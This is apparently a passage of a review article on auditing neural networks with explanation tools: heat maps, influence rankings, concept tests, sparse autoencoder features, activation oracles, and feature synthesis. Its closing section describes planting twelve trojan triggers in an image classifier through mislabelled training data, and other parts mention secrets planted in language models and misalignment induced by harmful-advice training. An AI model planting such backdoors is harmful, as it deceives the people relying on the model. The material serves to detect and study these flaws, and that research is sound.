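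The case that heat maps give no warning of an unknown signal is weaker. On the researchers' own scale, the score of 0.37 for plain gradients means that the maps of flawed and sound models were only weakly alike, yet the researchers still concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. They may be right, since two sound models trained from different random starting points could also produce rather different maps. Comparing pairs of sound models would show how much of the difference comes from the flaw.

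The measure also assumes that an unsuspecting auditor sees only clean images. In practice, her test images often come from the same source as the training images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test sets often contain the same spurious correlations. An auditor with such a test set would come across tagged radiographs without looking for them and would then face the false-alarm problem instead.

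### A dispute over the measures

In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* showed a further weakness in the similarity scores by applying them to heat maps of pure noise, which contain no information about any model. The noise scored 0.97 for detecting a known signal and above 0.99 on each of the other measures. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images, so the scores evidently depend heavily on the kind of image and how researchers prepare the maps. The labels "weak" and "high" may therefore mean different things in different experiments.

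The reply replaced the similarity scores with a test that is easier to interpret. For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models to classify simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell flawed models from sound ones, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

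With heat maps, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of shapes and at least 98% of the time on the other. With influential training examples, it was right 80% to 89% of the time on the first collection and 68% to 87% on the second. On the second collection, it could detect the flaw from heat maps even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unaffected class. The researchers could see nothing in those maps that would alert a person to the flaw.

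The explanations therefore contained more information about the flaw than the earlier conclusion suggests. But the signal was unknown only in a limited sense, because the classifier had learned from 70 models with that flaw. An auditor looking for a flaw nobody has thought of would not have example models from which a classifier could learn.

### A retest of the false alarms in 2026

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the false-alarm problem with newer experiments. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

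The networks trained with the informative watermark used it as a clue. They separated cats from dogs with a score of 0.92 when the watermark remained informative and 0.79 when it was equally common on both animals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then made heat maps with five methods, including integrated gradients, and measured how much importance fell on the watermark area compared with the average for the whole picture. The area received roughly twice the average importance when the picture had a watermark and about the average when it didn't. This held for all three kinds of network, including those trained without any watermarked pictures.

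Whether the test picture contained a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. When the researchers compared only the networks trained with informative and uninformative watermarks, the difference in training accounted for 2% or 3%. A simple edge-finding filter with no access to any network produced similar maps.

In another test, the researchers reversed the brightness scale, giving dark pixels high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed as well as before. But two of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, and integrated gradients did so for two of the three kinds of network. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a map mainly shows what a network has learned.

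The flaw in this experiment was milder than in the 2022 study, because the watermark was an imperfect clue and the networks still relied heavily on the animals. A stronger flaw might have made the maps differ more. The experiment also had no human participants, so it confirms that heat maps can raise false alarms but doesn't measure how often they mislead people.

### What influence rankings add

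Adebayo and colleagues found that the training images ranked most influential for a flawed model contained the signal more often when the test image did too. With ordinary test images, a statistical test found no significant difference between flawed and sound models, though this does not prove there was none. The auditor therefore had to start from a tagged radiograph.

They also found that a common check on rankings can be misleading. The check measures the share of top training images that belong to the same class as the test image, and a higher share is supposed to be better. But the share rose when the model was flawed. A shared tag ties the images of a class closely together, so a ranking can look more sensible because the model relies on the tag.

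The 2020 study had been more optimistic. For 50 test images with a spurious background, 91% of the most influential 1% of training images also had such a background. The significance of this figure depends on how common those backgrounds were in the full training data, which the researchers do not report alongside it. They called the result promising and asked for much more testing.

Influence rankings may be better than heat maps for finding wrong labels. When Adebayo and colleagues trained a network with 10% of its labels flipped, heat maps of a mislabelled image looked much the same as those from a network trained with the right label. Ranking training images by their influence on their own loss worked better. Someone working down that list would have had to check 11% of the training set, on average, to reach a given mislabelled image.

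*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines heat maps with influential training examples. In one experiment, the researchers added a patch to training images so that the network would rely on it. An ordinary heat map of a misclassified photograph could not show the patch, because the photograph did not contain it. Heat maps also cannot show a trojan's trigger in an image that lacks it. The researchers then made heat maps of the training images that had most influenced the mistake, and these marked the patch. The maps gave the patch more importance when more of the training images contained it. An auditor who has the training data therefore does not need to start from an image that contains the signal.

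Recent results on language models are mixed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice. Training on examples with higher estimated influence produced more misalignment than training on those with lower estimated influence, but the researchers could not work out why. Scores for how wrong and how assertive the advice was correlated somewhat with influence, but selecting examples by those scores worked less well than selecting them by estimated influence. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. An influence ranking can therefore help an auditor find training examples worth reading, but she has to retrain the model to confirm that they matter.

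### The 200-person study

The measures above compare explanations with one another. Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers tested how people interpret them. Its 200 participants included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 52 people unfamiliar with the field.

The heat maps came from SmoothGrad. The table gives the median ratings with and without a warning about possible spurious signals, on a scale from 1 (would "definitely not" recommend the model) to 5 ("definitely").

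| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without the warning, people who saw explanations rated the flawed model lower by a statistically significant margin, so the explanations were not useless.

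But a company that wanted to release the model could easily treat a rating of 3 as permission. An audit can prevent harm only if somebody concludes that the model should not be released, or at least that it needs another test. The study contains no evidence that the typical unwarned participant reached either conclusion.

A lower rating also doesn't necessarily mean that people saw the flaw. Those who saw influential examples gave the sound model a 3 as well, so this display seems to have led people to give middling ratings to both models. Heat maps did better: the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 3 for the flawed one. However, the researchers compared each display with the predictions-only group and did not directly establish that people rated flawed models lower than sound ones.

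The warning did not lower the flawed model's median rating among people who saw heat maps, though a median on a five-point scale may miss small shifts in opinion. Among people who saw only predictions, those who were warned even gave the flawed model a higher median rating than the sound one.

### The 2020 debugging study

The earlier study by Adebayo and colleagues had 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning. They played the role of quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of heat map, then rated how ready the model was to be sold and chose a reason for their rating.

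One model was sound, and another had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The rest made obvious errors because they were trained on random labels, had random weights in the last layer or were shown unfamiliar breeds. Participants clearly rejected the models with obvious errors, but they mostly cited the models' wrong predictions as their reason and rarely cited the heat maps.

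The background model was harder to judge. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so its predictions presumably looked fine. The researchers report these average ratings:

| Heat map | Sound model | Background model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With two of the heat maps, people rated the flawed model much lower than the sound one, but with integrated gradients they rated it slightly higher. For every kind of map, most people said it did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Many people therefore noticed that something was wrong, but some still recommended the model.

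In the 2020 study, the median ratings with the three heat maps were 2, 2 and 3, and the researchers concluded that participants were unsure and did not convincingly reject the background model. In the 2022 study, they described a median of 2 with concept scores as a rejection. By that standard, participants in 2020 rejected the background model with two of the three heat maps, so the 2020 results are better for heat maps than the paper's summary suggests.

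The 2020 task may have been easier because the flaw filled the whole background and was in every photograph that participants saw from that model. A beagle cut out and placed in front of a canyon may also look suspicious without a heat map. No participants saw predictions alone, so the study cannot show how much the maps contributed. The 2022 study added that comparison. The studies' teams overlapped, and both studies used dog breeds, so independent experiments with other tasks would add a lot.

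### From a few maps to a general claim

Participants in these studies had to judge a whole model from a handful of explanations. Auditors do the same when they look at ten heat maps and conclude that the classifier "looks at the joint". *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) proposes checking such conclusions by turning the general claim into a rule and counting how often the rule is true.

The first example is a classifier of film reviews. In one sentence, the word "memorable" has an attribution of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it counts strongly towards a positive verdict. A reader might conclude that the model gives a lot of weight to strongly positive words. This conclusion can be stated as the rule that any word more positive than "memorable" has an attribution between 0.48 and 1. Three numbers then measure how good the rule is.

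- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of those words whose attribution falls in the predicted range.
- Sharpness is the chance that the attribution of a randomly chosen word falls outside that range, so a vague rule scores low.

The rule about positive words had a coverage of 1.6%, a sharpness of 99.8% and a validity of only 3.1%, so it was precise but nearly always wrong. The researchers had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1 to make the rule right 90% of the time. With that range, the rule means little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive verdict. The researchers also expected words such as "the" and "of" to have almost no effect, with attributions between −0.05 and 0.05, but this was true of only 64% of them.

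The researchers then simulated auditors who inspect 1, 10 or 30 explanations and generalise from them in several ways. Rules drawn from a single explanation were unreliable. With ten explanations, only one combination of method and rule reached a validity above 80%. Rules that started from a prior belief about the model did badly because the beliefs were often wrong. Separate rules for every word did better, but 30 explanations produced more than 500 rules, too many for anyone to take in.

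Zhou and colleagues wrote their own set of nine rules using an interface that highlights words the current rules do not cover or get wrong. On new sentences, the set covered every word and was right 89% of the time. Because the rules' ranges were wide, random attributions would have been right about 75% of the time. Writing such a set took about three hours. One useful finding was that the model gave more negative predictions when removing small words made a sentence ungrammatical.

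*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes another way to summarise many explanations, which is to sort heat maps into clusters and look for unusual ones. This method drew attention to photographers' watermarks in pictures of horses, but a person still has to decide whether a cluster reflects a flaw. Clark and colleagues question what this famous example proves, because their heat maps highlighted watermarks whether or not the network had learned to use them.

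The same objection applies to a rule with high validity. An auditor might find that the hospital tag receives about twice the average importance in nearly all tagged radiographs. This would correctly summarise the heat maps, but the watermark experiment suggests it could be equally true of a sound model. Zhou and colleagues address whether people generalise correctly from explanations, and leave it to other tests to establish whether the explanations are faithful.

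### Confirming a suspected signal

The best argument for heat maps is that they can help confirm a suspicion about a visible signal. Adebayo and colleagues accept this if the auditor chooses images that contain the signal and asks about the class she thinks it predicts. Under these conditions, the heat maps of flawed models did highlight tags and stripes.

A highlighted tag is not enough on its own to confirm an auditor's suspicion, however, because the heat maps of sound models highlighted the tag too. She could compare the model's maps with those of a model known to be sound, but she will rarely have one. Computing the spurious score is easier, and she hardly needs the heat map for that once she suspects a tag.

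Heat maps may still be useful in the step before that, as an easy way to find things to test. They can draw attention to a corner of the image the auditor would have ignored, and a false alarm then means only one more experiment. They help much less with a flaw that has no location. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner, which a heat map can't highlight because the scanner isn't in the radiograph.

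## Concepts, internal features and their descriptions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Concept methods search the activations for patterns that a person would recognise, such as stripes, snow or the look of radiographs from one scanner. A heat map cannot mark the type of scanner, but an auditor who suspects that it influences the network can use these methods to look for it.

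### Testing a concept that somebody has named

The best-known concept method is TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. It tests whether a concept chosen by a person affects the score for a class. An auditor who suspects that a hip-fracture classifier relies on scanner A would proceed like this:

1. Collect radiographs from scanner A and a second set from other scanners.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
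3. Fit a flat boundary that separates the two sets of activations. The direction that crosses this boundary at right angles, towards scanner A, is the concept activation vector.
4. Take radiographs of fractured hips and work out, for each one, whether the fracture score would rise if its activations moved slightly in that direction.
5. Count the share of radiographs for which it would rise.

In symbols, the result is the share of inputs *x* in the class for which

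∇h(a(*x*)) · *v* > 0

Here *a*(*x*) is the list of activations, *h* computes the class score from them, and *v* is the concept activation vector. If the fracture score would rise for 170 of 200 radiographs, the result is 0.85.

The count ignores how much the score would rise, so 0.85 could reflect a strong influence or a trivial one. Even a direction fitted to two random sets of images produces some result, so the auditor should compare her result with those from random sets before interpreting it.

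The vector may also capture differences unrelated to the scanner itself. If scanner A is in the emergency department, for example, its radiographs may differ in the patients' positions. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, repeat a warning from earlier work that methods like TCAV find concepts that correlate with a model's predictions but do not necessarily cause them.

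TCAV suits an auditor who already has a suspicion, like the warned participants who rejected the flawed dog-breed classifiers after seeing concept scores.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts. It is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

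*z* = f(W₁*a* + b₁)

*â* = W₂*z* + b₂

Here *a* is the original list of activations, *z* is the long list, and *â* is the rebuilt version. The function f typically turns negative numbers into zeros. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to bring *â* close to *a* while keeping most entries in *z* at zero, either by penalising large values in *z* or by allowing only a fixed number of nonzero entries.

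Each entry in *z* is a feature. Kerrigan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology. The model has 768 activations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active for any one token.

Because only a few features can be used at a time, training favours features that each represent something that recurs in the data, such as sports statistics. Individual neurons in the original model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers hope that features will be easier to interpret. Training does not guarantee this, and some features have no clear pattern.

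The rebuilt activations are also only an approximation, so a feature is something a second network has learned about the model rather than a component of the model. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this gap for image classifiers by making the classifier compute its output from the rebuilt activations. It also restricts the classifier's other layers so that the features' contributions add up exactly to the class score. In one picture of a school bus, a feature for the colour yellow accounts for 4.3% of the score. This method only works for classifiers built this way, so it does not help an auditor who receives an ordinary finished network. Even when the contributions add up, someone still has to work out what each feature stands for.

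### Naming the features

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without descriptions. A single layer may have tens of thousands of them, so researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) outlines the standard procedure. Software collects snippets of text that activate the feature, a language model describes what the snippets have in common, and another language model uses the description to predict which new snippets will activate the feature. The description gets a higher score when these predictions are more accurate.

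Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use three such scores:

- For the detection score, a language model reads the name and sorts a mixture of snippets into those that activate the feature and those that do not.
- For the fuzz score, it sees snippets with some words marked and judges whether those words activated the feature or were picked at random.
- For the embedding score, software converts the name and the snippets into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and checks whether the name is closer to the snippets that activate the feature.

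All three scores range from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If 10 of 20 snippets activate a feature and the language model sorts 17 of the 20 correctly, the name's detection score is 0.85. A name with a high detection score and a low fuzz score probably describes the right topic but doesn't specify which words activate the feature.

The test of a feature's name is easy because the snippets that do not activate the feature come from random text. Kerrigan and colleagues found a feature that responds to two Nintendo consoles, the Wii and the DS. The name "video games" would separate the snippets that activate it from random text very well, even if the feature ignored every other console. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a name with a good score may fail when the data change.

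These scores also measure only what activates a feature, not how the feature affects the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), one feature responds mainly to sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model produce words related to war. The feature seems to stand for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a reader would not infer from the activating sentences or the output words alone.

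Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a feature's name matched its effect on a model's output. They amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same with two random features. A language model then picked the text that matched the name. For one set of features from Gemma 2, an open model from Google, it picked correctly for 49% of names based on text snippets that activate the feature and 57% of names based on the words the feature promotes, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Names based on snippets were better for predicting what activates a feature, and names based on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

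### The parts of a feature display

Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool for exploring the features of text classifiers. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar tool for language models that generate text. Together, the two tools have most of the parts common in feature displays.

The most prominent part of SAEfarer's feature page is a list of the snippets that activate the feature most strongly, with a coloured line under each token showing its activation. These snippets tend to make a feature look more specific than it is, so someone who reads only the top of the list will probably choose too narrow a name. The strongest examples for one feature were all about nuclear weapons, but weaker ones concerned international conflict in general. Another feature seemed to stand for the Space Shuttle, but it also responded weakly to "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated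 to space.

Both tools let users type their own text and see whether it activates the feature. In an example from ConceptViz, a user found a feature that seemed to represent heroes. It responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to Hercules or the legendary Chinese hero Sun Wukong, so the user concluded that it was specific to franchises. A list of activating snippets could not have shown this, because it leaves out text that doesn't activate the feature.

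SAEfarer also links features to the classifier's predictions and errors. The user can choose a kind of mistake, such as science articles that the model classifies as business, and rank the features by how often that mistake occurs in articles that activate them. If 200 articles activate a feature and 30 of them are science articles classified as business, the feature scores 15%. The ranking helps an auditor decide which of the 6,144 features to inspect first. But it counts weak and strong activations equally, and Kerrigan and colleagues stress that it shows only correlation. A feature for technology companies might rank first just because articles about them are hard to classify.

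Steering tests for an effect directly. ConceptViz adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A positive steering strength amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. One user steered a feature named "references to plants and plant-related topics" while the model continued a sentence about a beautiful garden. Amplifying the feature produced more text about plants, and suppressing it moved the text towards surroundings and emotions. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but on ordinary text the feature may never reach the strength that the user chooses.

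ConceptViz can also help users find errors in a feature's name. It plots text segments by how strongly they activate the feature and how close they are in meaning to the name. If segments activate the feature strongly but have little to do with its name, the name may leave something out. For the plant feature, one such segment used "plant" to mean a factory. If segments match the name but barely activate the feature, the name may cover too much.

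But the user has to find the feature before they can see this plot. ConceptViz compares the user's query with the features' automatically generated names, so a badly named feature may never appear in the search results.

### What users of the two tools were asked to do

Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five doctoral students who researched interpretability. After a tutorial and practice, each student spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier and then gave feedback in an interview. Their answers to a standard usability questionnaire averaged 79 out of 100, which counts as "good".

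The interviews are more informative than the score. Students wanted to see whole articles because a snippet often did not show whether the classifier had made a mistake or the article was mislabeled. When a user copied a snippet into the text box, the feature could respond differently because the rest of the article was missing. One student thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the [sparse autoencoders]".

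Li and colleagues recruited 12 computer science students who had taken part in research on language models. Each had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their choice. They then rated the tool's parts and its overall usability on a five-point scale, and the average ratings were between 4.33 and 4.67. The paper does not report how many students found a suitable feature or how long they took.

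Neither evaluation had a comparison group using another tool, and neither used a model with a planted flaw. They show that people with relevant training could use these displays and liked them, but they do not measure whether anyone understood a model better or would have found something wrong with it. The film-review and income experiments by Hase and Bansal are a reason not to infer either from ratings.

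### Features that stay silent

An auditor might use a feature named "harmful requests" to search a million conversations. She would need to know how often the feature activates when somebody makes a harmful request, and she cannot learn this from the snippets that activate it.

Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 snippets that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new snippets that activated it. They did not give the model a name for the feature, so a bad name could not have lowered the result. In early trials, including automatically generated names had made the new snippets less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some names were too general.

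The researchers sampled 10,000 features from a very large sparse autoencoder and kept 2,061 that were common enough and still responded to shortened snippets. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability. Most features were reasonably sensitive, but 82 of the 1,347 responded to at most half of the new snippets, and 23 to at most a fifth.

People then compared the new snippets with the old ones without knowing where each text came from. They judged 62 snippets that had failed to activate a feature and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the examples that did activate it. They gave the same rating to 83% of texts that had activated the feature. The failures to activate were therefore mostly due to the features rather than the snippets.

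An auditor cannot tell from a feature's name or score whether it is among the six per cent of well-scored features with low sensitivity. The true share could be higher, because the researchers excluded nearly four-fifths of the features, and those that remained may have been simpler. Larger sparse autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, so adding features does not solve the problem.

One known reason a general feature misses some examples of its concept is that a more specific feature can take over from it. Because training rewards using few features at a time, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra if another feature already covers algebra. Someone using the mathematics feature to search for mathematics would then miss the algebra, with no sign of the error.

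### Experts check the names

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help people find such failures. For each of 16,384 features in a version of Gemma 2, it shows the activating snippets, names from three language models, and the three scores for each name. Three experts each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories. They labelled roughly 100 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest.

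| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names describe the feature well | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Feature has no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Names miss a pattern in spelling or form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Names miss a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Taken at face value, the results mean that about half the features lacked an adequate name, mostly because they didn't respond to anything coherent. One expert also found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature. This division was arbitrary, and nobody could have seen it by examining only one of the features.

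The totals are rough, because the classifier produced nearly all of them. Kim and colleagues compared the labels for 233 features with a reference set that one of the researchers had prepared with the help of a language model. On a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight, the experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. (These features were harder than average, since the tool deliberately sends ambiguous ones to the experts.)

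The comparison with a fully automatic rule, which used the scores alone, is more useful to an auditor. The rule classified 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set as well explained and only 10% as incoherent, while individual experts with their classifiers correctly identified 67% to 87%. But the rule accepted names with an average score of just 0.35, so stricter automatic checks might do better. The reference set also reflects one researcher's judgement.

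Suggested descriptions can influence the people who check them. One expert read the descriptions before the snippets and later changed three verdicts from inadequate to well explained. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first interpretation one sees. At least one of the changes may have been right, since the expert had found phrases such as "citation omitted" that fitted the description "missing". The other two experts looked at the snippets first and did not show the effect. Three people are too few to establish it, but reading the snippets first takes no extra effort.

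### Do people notice an imprecise concept?

Some displays for image classifiers show a set of picture snippets without naming the concept, so the user has to work out what the snippets have in common. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested how people interpret such sets when the snippets do not quite match the picture the model classified.

The 33 participants evaluated a mock AI system for judging whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Müller put together all its decisions and explanations by hand to control how they differed. Each explanation consisted of five snippets that supposedly showed what the system had detected in the picture. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the system had performed.

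| What the snippets had in common with the picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Same action and same position relative to the tracks | 62.8 |
| Same position, but various actions | 54.8 |
| Same position, but the same wrong action in every snippet | 56.6 |
| Same action, but various positions | 39.9 |
| Only a surface feature, such as red clothing | 31.9 |

People rated snippets with various actions about the same as snippets that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected them to welcome the variety, because it suggests that the system has learned that being on the tracks is dangerous whatever the person is doing there. People were much stricter about the person's position, which they apparently considered essential.

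The snippets that shared only a surface feature most closely resemble a spurious signal. People gave them the lowest ratings, so they noticed something was wrong. But when asked to describe what the system had seen, they mentioned a surface feature in only 42% of cases, and some just wrote "person" or "man". When they agreed with the system's decision, they still gave these explanations an average rating of 44 if the decision was "dangerous" and 51 if it was "not dangerous".

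This suggests that people may sense a concept is wrong without working out what the model relies on. The experiment did not test this directly, because participants rated single decisions and were not looking for a flaw in the system. An auditor who repeatedly saw red clothing in the explanations might well notice that the model relies on it.

### Turning activations into sentences

Activation oracles dispense with lists of features. An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They run the original on some text and record its activations, then give the copy a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by one placeholder for each list of activations. At each placeholder, they add the recorded activations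 to the copy's own:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the copy's own list of activations and *v* is the recorded list. The formula scales *v* to the same magnitude as *h*, so activations from different places have a comparable effect.

The copy learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others concern the instructions the original model had received. In a third task, the copy predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. After this training, a user can ask the oracle any question, and it will produce an answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle could sometimes reveal information, such as a secret word, that a model had learned in further training and that appeared nowhere in the text.

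Natural-language autoencoders describe activations without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Each autoencoder combines two language models. The verbaliser turns a list of activations into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the long list of features.

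Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward as

reward = −2(1 − cos(*a*, *â*))

where *a* is the original list, *â* is the rebuilt one, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. A perfect reconstruction has a cosine of 1 and a reward of 0. A cosine of 0.9 gives −0.2.

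No correct descriptions of the activations exist to train on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports that training from scratch was unstable, so both models first learn from summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote of the preceding text. The descriptions therefore start out like summaries. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, they become more informative as reconstruction improves.

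### What a reader cannot check

Readers can check the name of a sparse autoencoder feature against the text snippets that activate the feature. An oracle or a verbaliser provides no such evidence for its descriptions, and the wrong ones are as fluent as the correct ones.

The reader also cannot tell where an oracle's answer came from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Suppose a user writes an angry message and the auditor asks whether the model regards the user as angry. The oracle could recover the message, recognise that it is angry and answer yes, even if the model had ignored the anger. Planted secrets that appear nowhere in the text are a better test, because reconstructing the text would not reveal them. But success on this test does not show how the oracle arrived at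 any other answer.

The problem with natural-language autoencoders is that the reward depends on whether the reconstructor can use a description, not on whether the description is true. A description could therefore identify activations without saying what they represent, much as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers applied directly to the activations were better at categorising them. Chalnev took the high figure mostly as confirmation that the reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good.

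*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), however, reports a test in which Qwen3-8B, an open language model, judged the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, for almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question. The descriptions therefore contained true information that the model did not give when asked directly. The reader in this test was an AI model, so it is not known whether people would benefit too. The result also does not show that the model uses an author's age for anything.

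An auditor with access to the reconstructor could delete a phrase from a description and see whether the rebuilt activations get worse. This would show whether the phrase helps reconstruction, but not whether it is true. She can learn more by testing the description against the model's behavior. For example, if it mentions that the user is a teenager, she can change the clues to the user's age and see whether the model's answers change.

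## Generated images that reveal a hidden trigger

Most of the displays described so far start from inputs the auditor already has. Suppose a classifier labels any photograph with a smiley sticker as a bullfrog. If none of the auditor's photographs has such a sticker, these displays cannot show her the problem.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, argue that explanation methods have rarely found previously unknown bugs, partly because they depend on a dataset. They add that an auditor who already has pictures of the trigger may learn just as much by looking at how the model handles them as from an explanation method. Their alternative is feature synthesis, which builds a new input that makes the model produce a chosen output.

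### Building a picture from an output

Feature synthesis uses the same gradients as a heat map, but it changes the pixels instead of colouring them. The software starts with random pixels, computes the gradient of the score for "bullfrog", shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for the picture *x* that maximises

F_c(*x*) − λR(*x*)

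where F_c is the score for class *c*, R is a penalty for pictures that look like noise, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

If the network has learned to associate a smiley with the class "bullfrog", an image generated to raise the bullfrog score may contain a smiley. It may also contain green skin and bulging eyes, which raise the score too. The ordinary features of a class can easily crowd out the trigger.

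When the trigger covers only part of a picture, the software can optimise a patch instead of a whole image. It pastes the patch onto many photographs at random positions and adjusts it to raise the average score across all of them. Because the patch has to work on almost any photograph, it cannot depend on the details of a single one.

### Pixels and image generators

When software optimises an image's pixels directly, it can set them to any values, and the result is often a texture that changes the audited network's output but means nothing to a person. The software can instead use an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. It keeps the generator fixed and adjusts the numbers until the picture makes the audited network give the chosen output. The result is usually easier to recognise because it is limited to pictures the generator can produce.

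However, a generator cannot show a trigger it cannot draw. Casper and colleagues warn that even a recognisable object in a generated image may influence the network through a hidden pattern in its pixels rather than what a person sees. An auditor who generates a picture of a fork should therefore test the model on photographs of real forks.

The researchers compared nine methods:

- TABOR optimises pixels and penalises large triggers. Its developers had used it to recover triggers of only a few pixels.
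- Adversarial patches also consist of freely adjustable pixels, with a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbours.
- Feature visualisation came in four versions. The software maximised either the output for the target class or ten internal neurons that contribute to it. It built the pictures either from waves (the Fourier versions) or with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position (the CPPN versions).
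- Two methods used an image generator. One searched for the best input to the generator, and the other retrained the generator to produce a whole range of effective patches.
- SNAFUE searched a large collection for real pictures that affect the network in a similar way to the generated patches.

The last two methods, the retrained generator and SNAFUE, were the researchers' own.

### Twelve planted triggers

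Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They trained the network further after giving a small share of the training images the wrong label. For each patch or style trigger, they altered and relabelled one image in 3,000. For each object trigger, they relabelled photographs that already contained the object, about one in 1,500, without altering them.

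| Type of trigger | Triggers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto the picture | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Object that appears naturally in the picture | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31% to 43% |

Half of the patches and styles worked on any photograph. Each of the others worked on only one class. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an orangutan but was not supposed to affect photographs of anything else. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, but an auditor could not tell from that drop what was wrong.

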